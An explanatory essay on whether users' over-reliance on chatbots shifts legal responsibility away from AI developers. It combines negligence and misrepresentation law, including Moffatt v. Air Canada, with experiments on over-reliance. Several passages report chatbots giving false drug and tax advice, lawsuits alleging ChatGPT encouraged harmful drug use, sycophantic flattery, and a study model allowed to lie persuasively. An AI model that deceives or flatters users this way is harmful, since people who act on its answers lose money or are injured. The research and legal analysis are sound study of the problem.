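# Whether user over-reliance on chatbots shifts responsibility away from AI developers

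## What is in dispute when a user acts on a chatbot's false answer?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, and some of their answers are false. These errors usually do little harm, because the user notices them or the matter is unimportant. Occasionally someone acts on a false answer and loses money or is injured. If that person could have checked the answer but did not, the company that built the chatbot can argue that the user was careless, and the user can reply that the company supplied the false answer. Courts have decided very few such disputes, so lawyers argue mostly from older rules about careless statements, defective goods and injured people who failed to look after themselves.

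A *false output* is an untrue statement by a chatbot, whatever caused the error. The *developer* is the company that builds and trains the model or assistant. A *deployer* is a business that offers a chatbot, often built by someone else, to its own customers. Air Canada was a deployer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held it liable for a false answer from its website chatbot. A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it develops ChatGPT and offers it directly to the public.

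*Over-reliance* means accepting a chatbot's output, or acting on it, beyond what its reliability warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this conduct from trust, which is a state of mind, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Users can also under-rely on a chatbot by rejecting correct answers, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats as potentially just as harmful. A user who checked everything would lose much of the benefit of having an assistant.

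Researchers often count any acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance. That works in an experiment, where the researcher knows the right answers, but it is a poor basis for finding fault. If an assistant gets 999 out of 1,000 questions about public holidays right, someone who accepts the one wrong answer has not relied on it more than its record warrants. Over-reliance is judged against how reliable the assistant really is, whereas carelessness is judged against what a sensible person in the user's position would have known and done. A user with no means of learning the error rate may over-rely and still have behaved sensibly, because fabricated content appears in the same fluent and often confident language as accurate content, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

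### Two invented cases

In the tax case, a self-employed designer asks an assistant when her annual return is due. The assistant gives a date a month too late. She files by that date, and the tax authority charges her a penalty. In one version, she has seen nothing to suggest a different deadline. In the other, the authority's reminder letter with the correct date is open on her desk.

In the medicine case, a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can add a common painkiller. The chatbot wrongly tells him the two are safe together, and he suffers internal bleeding. In one version, nothing alerts him to the danger. In the other, the painkiller's box carries a plain warning to people on blood thinners, and he takes the tablets without following it up.

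Both people use the developer's own app, so no separate deployer is involved. We also assume that the developer could have prevented each false output with reasonable care, for instance by having the assistant consult an official source. Otherwise, the developer would have done nothing wrong, so there would be no fault for the user's carelessness to reduce.

Two Romanian taxpayers owed significant penalties and interest after wrong advice from chatbots led them to misunderstand their obligations, according to the OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026), a brief machine-written entry in its register of AI incidents. In Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, an adviser describes an American client who got into difficulty after a chatbot wrongly assured them that they need not report crypto income under $3,000.

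The medical parallels come from lawsuits, and their facts remain allegations. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers David Rosenthal's suit against OpenAI. Rosenthal had asked whether he could take an antihistamine after a stimulant. He says ChatGPT replied that there were "no dangerous interactions" and that a daytime dose was fine, although the bottle was labeled for sleep. He claims that months of such exchanges caused a psychiatric crisis, not that the two drugs reacted with each other. The case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died in May 2025 after combining kratom, Xanax and alcohol, is closer to the invented one. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged the Xanax, as CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) recounts. They also say that ChatGPT at first refused to help him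 with drug use and warned of the risks, which a defendant might call a warning sign. Nelson seems to have had few doubts. He once told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right", according to the complaint as described in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026).

The tax case contains two disputes, one between the designer and the tax authority and one between the designer and the developer. In the first, the designer is responsible for her return. The American tax authority, the IRS, holds taxpayers responsible for their returns whatever a chatbot told them, according to CBS News' *AI tools like Gemini and Copilot can't do your tax return*. It may forgive a penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause, and relying on a professional adviser is a standard way to show that, according to the law firm Wood LLP. Whether relying on software also counts is less settled. In 2025, a district court let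 part of a refund claim go forward in which a taxpayer blamed TurboTax's advice for a late filing, as reported in Parker Tax Publishing's *Reasonable Cause Defense Based on Bad TurboTax Advice Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The second dispute, over whether the designer can recover the penalty from the developer, has its own rules. If the tax authority waives the penalty, she may have no loss to recover.

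### Duty, blame and liability

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" in "Varieties of Responsibility" (1967), and arguments about chatbots use three of them. A *duty* applies beforehand. For example, before anyone asks about medicines, the developer must take care over what its assistant is likely to say about them. *Blameworthiness* is a judgment made afterwards, and it normally requires that a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, of the risk. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay.

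Blame and legal liability often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A developer that releases an assistant knowing that it invents drug interactions is blameworthy even if every user happens to check with a pharmacist and nobody has grounds to sue. A hospital can also be liable without being to blame, because English law gives hospitals and employers some duties they cannot delegate. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, said in its July 2026 statement on AI and English civil law that a hospital will probably have to pay if an AI tool harms a patient, even if the hospital took care in adopting the tool. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to consider it.

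Saying that the user should have checked the answer is a judgment about the user's blame. Even if that judgment is correct, it leaves open whether the developer had a duty to prevent the error and how much of the loss the developer should pay for.

### Why nobody can sue the assistant

A lawsuit needs a defendant with legal personhood, which AI Frontiers' *It's too early to ban AI personhood* defines as the ability to bear rights and responsibilities. Software, unlike a company, lacks legal personhood, and the taskforce took this as a premise for English law. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer must often pay for an employee's wrongs, but only if the employee could be personally liable. Since an AI system cannot be, a developer is not vicariously liable for its chatbot in the way an airline is for its pilots. The user has to show that the company or its staff were careless.

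Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee to the list. These laws change little for an injured user, who already could not collect damages from a chatbot. California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", which presumably includes the user.

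Rosenthal's lawyers write that a reasonable AI product would have declined his requests and directed him to a doctor. This makes sense as shorthand for a design standard under which the developer should have built, tested and released the assistant to respond that way, since the assistant itself cannot have a duty. The taskforce took a similar approach to negligent false statements, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *New statement on liability for AI harms*. A court should look for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, and should not treat the output itself as the careless act.

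A developer's own documents may help show what standard it should be held to. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after allegedly following a ChatGPT plan to come off her medication, rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models' behavior. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers argue that OpenAI prevented users from overriding its rule against reproducing copyrighted text and could have done the same for prescription advice. This argument concerns a choice made by people at OpenAI, as a negligence claim must. OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court when that report was published.

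### Where a user's carelessness enters a negligence claim

Negligence is the main route to compensation where no contract settles who bears a loss, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the expert group that supported the taskforce. FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists four things the person suing must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. The user's conduct can be relevant to each.

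The first dispute is whether the developer owed the user a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. When the complaint is about a careless statement, courts commonly ask whether the listener could reasonably rely on it. In the tax case with the letter on the desk, the developer can argue that no sensible person would have relied on a chatbot for that date, so it owed the designer no duty on that point. It could also say that it built a general-purpose tool and cannot be responsible for every use. The taskforce thought a developer of general-purpose models unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for uses it could not foresee. But health questions are hardly unforeseeable, since OpenAI itself reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health.

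Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and the carelessness of users in general matters more here than that of the person suing. A developer may need fewer precautions if it can fairly expect people to verify a date, but it has reason to take more if it knows many of them will not. Users' failure to check answers, which a defendant might cite as an excuse, can therefore raise the standard it has to meet.

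The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. If the man on blood thinners would have taken the painkiller whatever the reply, his claim fails. If he took it because of the reply, the reply is still a cause even though he didn't heed the box. The developer would have to show that his conduct was a *superseding cause*, an act so independent or unforeseeable that it ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability. That is hard to show when he did what the answer told him was safe.

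Damage is the loss itself, and a user can make it worse. If the designer ignores the penalty notice for a year while interest builds up, she will struggle to recover that interest.

A user who proves all four elements may still face the defence of *contributory negligence*, which is the injured person's own lack of care. It once barred a claim but now usually reduces the damages, in most American states through percentages of *comparative fault*. The defence does not require the user to have owed anyone a duty, because it concerns the user's failure to protect themselves. California's basic negligence statute, which the California Legislature quotes in its analysis of the bill on autonomous AI, makes people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause, except to the extent that the victims brought the injuries on themselves. The taskforce expects the defence to apply to AI in the ordinary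 way. Its example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. Because that driver knew of the danger, the example is less useful for judging a user who merely failed to check, which is the more common complaint about people who trust chatbots.

### Why a lost sum and an injured body get different treatment

Courts ask the same basic questions about physical and financial harm, but they are much more reluctant to find a duty of care when the only loss is financial. Carelessness that could foreseeably cause physical injury is often enough to create a duty. For purely financial loss, courts generally want more, such as a relationship in which one party took on responsibility for the accuracy of what it told the other.

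Part of the reason is scale. A careless driver can hit only so many people, while one false sentence about tax can lose money for everyone who reads it. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo, in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". His worry only partly fits chatbots, because each reply goes to a single user who asked for it, though the same error may go out to thousands. Courts also value people's bodies more than their money, and assume that people can more easily protect their money, through contracts and insurance.

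The difference extends to product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. In England those rules cover death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not a tax penalty. The man in the medicine case may also be unable to rely on them, because English law probably does not count pure software as goods. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body, intends to review that position.

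The designer's carelessness is therefore likely to come up early, in the argument over duty, where it can defeat her whole claim, while the injured man's carelessness is more likely to come up later, as a reason to reduce his compensation. The two cases are not entirely distinct, since his injury also came about through words he chose to believe.

### Three possible answers

In the medicine case with the warning on the box, one answer is that responsibility moves to the user, because he had the correct information in front of him, and the developer owes him nothing. Another is that responsibility is divided, so that if a court put the user's share at 30 percent, he would bear that part of the loss and the developer the rest. A third is that the developer remains fully responsible, and the user's failure to heed the warning is a separate fault. On this view, the developer's failure is as serious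 as it would have been if the box had carried no warning.

Someone can accept different answers for duty, blame and liability. Compensation should not exceed the loss, so any part of the loss that the user bears is a part the developer does not pay. Whether blame is limited in the same way is contested. One could consistently believe that the developer had a full duty and deserves full blame, and still think it fair for the man to receive only part of his damages. With a blank box, it is much harder to argue that responsibility shifts to him, since his only failure was not looking for a warning that nobody had shown him.

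## Why do users over-rely, and could they have caught the error?

The man whose painkiller box was blank could still have called a pharmacist. How careless he was depends partly on what other people do in his position. If most of them accept a chatbot's answer without checking it, a developer should expect that. If most of them check, or notice the error as they read, the failure looks more like his own. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on this, though few involve a real tax return or a real drug.

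### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by setting up a chatbot to give some wrong answers, letting people use it, and counting how often a person's final answer matches the chatbot's. Better designs add a group that works without the chatbot, since some people would have got the question wrong anyway.

This count combines several things a court would want to separate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review that tabulates 18 studies, distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A user can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification, so there is least evidence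 about what the user was thinking.

Chatbots are also harder to study and to check than older decision aids. A program that labels a scan normal or abnormal is either right or wrong, but a chatbot may write five paragraphs in which only one date is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that because a chatbot can discuss so many subjects, it can seem competent in some where it isn't. Asking it "are you sure?" is a poor test because models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, according to earlier work surveyed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Users also can't check everything. Earlier research cited in *The Decision to Verify* found claims worth checking in 88 percent of utterances in information-seeking conversations.

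### How often people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Some worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people working alone got about 46 percent right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who could use the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was correct and about 31 percent when it was wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, those who opened the chat followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

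The fall in accuracy is a better indicator of harm than the 79.8 percent figure, which has had the most attention. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, so the chatbot's errors explain only some of the mistakes. But a fall of 15 percentage points is still large, given that people were free to ignore the advice.

Laziness explains part of users' over-reliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to adopt wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to. In the third experiment, though, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they were right, which reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

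Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of correct answers. In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed several of them with a chatbot or, in a comparison group, read a one-line hint. The last question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. On that question, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer.

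| What the student had experienced in the four earlier rounds | Switched to the wrong answer after a conversation | Switched after a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Advice always wrong, student never told the results | 48% | 16% |
| Advice always wrong, student told the right answer each time | 21% | 6% |

About 3 percent would have switched by chance alone. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which no ordinary assistant's developer does, so the 48 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The difference between the rows is more useful, because it shows that students grew wary if they learned the right answers but otherwise kept trusting a chatbot that had been wrong every time. In an earlier experiment with 128 students, on questions where they felt unsure, 89 percent switched after four rounds of wrong advice and 90 percent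 after four rounds of right advice. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of error, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build slowly as the chatbot proved reliable.

People rely less on an AI tool when they can easily see its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI tool to make diagrams, with error rates of 10, 30 or 50 percent, and those who saw more errors used it less. Errors in a diagram are usually visible at once, but the designer in the tax case learns that her date was wrong only when the penalty notice arrives, perhaps months later. Until then, she has had no feedback that would make her more careful.

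### Can users tell a false answer from a true one?

Users can catch errors to some extent if they already know something about the subject. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about 20 percent of the wrong advice they looked at and only 7 percent of the right advice. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, students began by discussing a question they felt confident about with a chatbot. When the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 84 percent of the time if it was true and 57 percent of the time if it was false. This difference disappeared on questions where they felt unsure. In the first experiment, they accepted 76 percent of true answers and 82 percent of false ones on such questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

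People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which weakens the argument that the user should have noticed the error. A tax adviser might see at a glance that the designer's date was a month out, but the designer asked because she didn't know the right date. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a 2026 study, found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. A chatbot may therefore also make users less aware of their own ignorance, which would otherwise lead them to look elsewhere.

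Developers may have information about an answer's reliability that users lack. A language model's internal probabilities roughly indicate how likely its answer is to be right, but its usual wording does not convey this well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence and its accuracy. People were able to use the information once they had it. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that language models still have difficulty computing such uncertainty reliably, so developers cannot easily provide it.

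### What wording, length, warmth and flattery do

People tend to mistake fluency and length for accuracy, according to earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues. Explanations can have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues single out as the cleanest evidence on this point, adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they had links to sources where they could check the answer, or when they could see inconsistencies.

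A chatbot's warmth may make users more likely to accept its errors. *The Decision to Verify*, by Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne, tested this directly by giving 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Roughly half the group saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same content rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided what to trust, and some of those disliked it. The finding is only suggestive, because it was narrowly statistically significant and warmth had no clear effect on overall accuracy or on whether people checked the answers.

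Chatbots' agreement with users probably contributes to over-reliance too. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can reinforce existing beliefs and discourage scrutiny. Jones and colleagues found in their transcripts that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but this is a correlation, since nobody assigned some chatbots to flatter and others not to.

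People readily take advice from other people, but the chatbot's way of presenting a case seems to add to that readiness. Jones and colleagues' last experiment, with 386 adults, compared a chatbot with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83 percent of the time and with the humans 65 percent. The gap between conversations and one-line hints also suggests that presentation matters. However, the human advisers wrote messages about a quarter as long and were other participants with no special knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot would persuade people more often than a pharmacist would.

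### Many users check, with mixed results

Many users check at least some of what chatbots tell them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could use any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. If using other AI tools and asking the chatbot follow-up questions also count as checking, 87 percent checked at least one answer. Some participants were too suspicious and rejected correct answers because they thought a chatbot couldn't answer the question.

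People who checked the chatbot's answers differed from those who didn't mainly in how much they trusted chatbots. Those with high trust were much less likely to open an ordinary website, and whether the answer was false made no detectable difference. So people who checked did so out of habit, not because they noticed something wrong with the answer.

Checking other sources also helped less than one would hope. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so the difference may come from the kind of people who use them. The choice of questions partly explains these results. The researchers looked for facts on which sources conflict, and planted the wrong answer that appeared most often in search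 results. One question asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, for France. The chatbot's answer was 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, so a careful person could easily check it and still get the question wrong.

Two other studies described in *The Decision to Verify* also suggest that searching the web does not reliably help people catch errors. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, people who searched the web while answering medical questions with an AI were less inclined to agree with it blindly, but they were still less accurate than a group with no AI. In five experiments on false news, Aslett and colleagues found that searching made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. News stories are a special case, because a search for a fabricated story often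 leads to more copies of it.

The number of checkers is probably inflated too, because most people who began the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed had a "Web Search" button next to the chatbot. Pew Research Center (2025) analyzed the everyday browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches without one, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked on a source cited in the summary about 1 percent of the time. Not clicking isn't the same as over-relying, and many searches are too trivial to check, but a developer that cites the links under its answers as a defense should take into account how rarely people follow them.

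Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants, most of them students, to see what people do between reading a chatbot's answer and using it. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that had errors planted in its answers. In the travel task, participants who let many errors through copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who let few through copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. The careful participants also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, and one of them wrote, "I had a rough outline in my mind."

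A smaller cluster of nine participants is perhaps the most relevant to the question of fault. They paused for a long time, as if in doubt, then typed a question to the chatbot and accepted its answer. They did some checking, but with the same chatbot that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it to defend its mistakes. Nine people is a very small sample, and the researchers had to interpret what the pauses meant. The study also pushed people toward the chatbot, because participants had to use it and risked losing pay if they didn't engage seriously. Still, the behavior was regular enough for software to detect, and Liu and colleagues hope to use it to prompt users who are about to accept an answer unread. A developer that records how people use its product could look for similar patterns.

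### What warnings change

Most chatbots display a small-print warning that they can make mistakes, but it seems to change very little. Blanchard and colleagues, who focus mainly on advisers that organizations offer to customers, patients or staff, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. People can evidently believe that chatbots make mistakes without suspecting the answer they are reading. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source, the warning lowered general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

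Stronger measures against over-reliance can make people rely too little on chatbots. In a study of 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that left the reader to work out the conclusion. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but none reliably helped people accept good advice while rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on the advice.

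Disclaimers may fail partly because they are repeated so often. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) observes that the same standard disclaimer often appears on many kinds of answer, from recipes to drug doses. Telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues covering three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues add that a company can undo its own warning by marketing the tool as already vetted.

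The painkiller box in the medicine case carries a much more specific warning than the small print under a chat window, because it names the danger and the people at risk. None of these experiments tested medicine packaging, but if specific warnings do work better, ignoring the box is stronger evidence that the man was careless than ignoring a line he has scrolled past hundreds of times. How much legal weight a disclaimer carries is a separate question.

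### How far this carries over to the two cases

Chatbots in laboratory studies are usually wrong half the time or more, far more often than real ones. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions that current models got wrong, and wrote most of their own. Trusting an assistant that is nearly always right can be sensible, so the acceptance rates above are weak evidence of how careless real users are. However, the students in Jones and colleagues' study became wary only after seeing the chatbot fail, and someone whose assistant has been right for a year has had almost no chance to learn that caution.

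Participants in these experiments also didn't risk a penalty or a hemorrhage, and people may check more when the stakes are that high. Small payments helped somewhat in Shaw and Nave's study. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people scrutinize different kinds of content, so we have little basis for assuming that users who accept a trivia answer without checking it will check a medical one.

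The evidence that over-reliance is foreseeable is fairly strong. Different research groups, using different tasks and models, found that many people accept false answers and that a general warning does little to stop them. A developer can plan for this without knowing which users will do it, but it does need to watch people use the product, because testing the model alone can mislead. Bean and colleagues, whose trial Blanchard and colleagues summarize, gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods. Much of what the models could do never reached the users' answers, which is a different problem from blind acceptance.

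On this evidence, it is unreasonable to expect the designer to have spotted the wrong date by reading the answer closely, because she had no knowledge to test it against. She could have caught the error by looking the date up. A tax deadline has one official source, which takes a minute to find and settles the question, unlike the disputed trivia that Yazan's participants struggled with. The 82 people who looked up everything show that such diligence is possible, but not that it is normal, and she had no reason to check.

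The designer has reason to doubt the chatbot if the reminder letter is open on her desk. Jones and colleagues found that a fluent argument can talk students out of even a correct and confident belief, so a chatbot could conceivably talk her out of the right date. But the students had to rely on memory because the rules forbade them to look anything up, while the designer could have reread the letter.

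## When does the law treat reliance on a false statement as reasonable?

The reminder letter on the designer's desk could defeat her whole claim. A victim's carelessness usually only reduces the damages, but someone who sues over a false statement must prove, as part of her case, that she relied on it and that her reliance was reasonable. If she can't prove both, she recovers nothing, however careless the developer was.

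Courts expect little care from the victim of a lie and more from someone who relied on someone else's honest mistake, so reasonable reliance is easier to prove when the plaintiff alleges a lie.

### What she has to prove

*Negligent misrepresentation* is a false statement, made without reasonable care, that causes loss to someone who relies on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian chatbot decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal listed five elements, taken from a 1993 judgment of Canada's Supreme Court. The speaker must have owed the listener a duty of care, the statement must have been untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and the speaker must have made it negligently. The listener must have reasonably relied on it, and that reliance must have caused a loss. English and American courts use similar lists.

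The designer must actually have acted on the chatbot's answer, so she can't blame the chatbot if she had always planned to file on the later date. Her reliance must also have been *reasonable*, meaning that a careful person in her circumstances would have relied on the answer too. Courts look at much the same facts when they decide whether the speaker owed a duty at all, so her failure to check can count against her twice. Some courts instead treat careless reliance as a partial defense, which would leave her with reduced damages.

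### How careful the victim of a lie has to be

American courts require only *justifiable reliance* in fraud cases, where the speaker knows a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the American law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. People may rely on a fraudulent statement of fact even if an investigation would have exposed it (section 540), but not if they know it is false or its falsity is obvious to them (section 541).

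In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a man buys land after the seller lies that it is free of mortgages. He can recover even if he could have found the mortgage by walking across the street to the registry. In another, a seller shows a buyer a horse with one eye and calls it sound. The buyer can't recover, because he could have seen that the claim was false with the slightest look.

The choice of test decided the appeal in the US Supreme Court's *Field v. Mans* (1995). The Fields had sold property to a company belonging to Mans, who still owed them money, and they could demand early repayment if the property changed hands. Mans asked them to waive that right without revealing that he had already transferred the property. When he went bankrupt, the lower courts released him from the debt because the Fields had been unreasonable to rely on him without further enquiry. The Supreme Court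 held that this test was too strict and sent the case back. On its reading of the Restatement, justifiable reliance depends on the particular person and circumstances, so an inexperienced buyer may be justified in believing something that an expert would have recognised as false.

English judges had taken a similar view a century earlier, in *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881). Redgrave, a solicitor, persuaded Hurd to buy his house and join his practice by overstating what the practice earned. He offered Hurd papers that would have revealed the truth, but Hurd didn't study them. The Court of Appeal released Hurd from the contract anyway. It held that a person who induces a contract with a false statement cannot use as a defense that the other side could have discovered the truth.

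This leniency is based on fairness between the two parties. A liar who blames the victim for being gullible is asking to profit from the gullibility he exploited. That reasoning is weaker when the speaker made an honest mistake, since the speaker and listener may have been similarly careless.

Chatbot users will rarely benefit from the fraud test. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A developer that fails to stop its assistant from giving wrong tax dates usually did not intend it to give them.

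*Redgrave* does not help the designer much either. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that this kind of English claim requires one party's false statement to induce the other to enter a contract. The designer was already using the assistant when it gave her the wrong date. She would be closer to Hurd's position if the developer had advertised that the assistant checked every deadline against official sources, and she had subscribed because of that.

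### How careful the listener has to be when the speaker was only careless

Section 552 of the Restatement sets out the American rule for careless statements that cause financial loss. It covers people who, in the course of business, supply false information to guide others in their business transactions and fail to take reasonable care. Section 552 also uses the phrase "justifiable reliance", but section 552A denies recovery to a person who was negligent in relying. The listener therefore has to meet the standard of a careful person, which many courts call reasonable reliance.

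Section 552 also limits who can sue. The speaker must have meant to guide the person who suffered the loss, or a limited group to which that person belongs, in the transaction at issue or a similar one. A self-employed designer's tax return is arguably a business matter, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant could argue that it never meant to guide a limited group of people in anything so specific.

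Section 311, which covers physical injury, has no such restriction to business. A person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone acts in reasonable reliance on it. The speaker can be careless either in finding out the facts or in expressing them. The man on blood thinners whose painkiller box was blank has a good argument under this section. If the box had carried a plain warning and he had ignored it, his reliance might have been unreasonable, which would defeat this claim entirely. His lawyers would then have good reason to argue that the developer designed the assistant carelessly, because his own lapse would usually only reduce the damages in that kind of claim.

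In England, the law on careless statements and financial loss starts with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank supplied a favorable reference "without responsibility". The client went out of business, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, said for the first time that a careless statement could create liability for purely financial loss if the speaker had assumed responsibility to the listener. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had expressly refused that responsibility.

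Reasonable reliance is part of what Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* calls a "special relationship". In *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Reid described a relationship in which the person seeking information or advice plainly trusts the other to take care, that trust is reasonable, and the other knows or ought to know of it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which was not to accept requests after travel.

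Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and another for the return journey five days later, then applied for the discount on November 17. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

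Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was a consumer.

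Air Canada's argument about the link is one many companies would make, since the correct answer was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other was not, so the reliance was reasonable. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price, so the reliance had caused the loss.

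The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what it calculated Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

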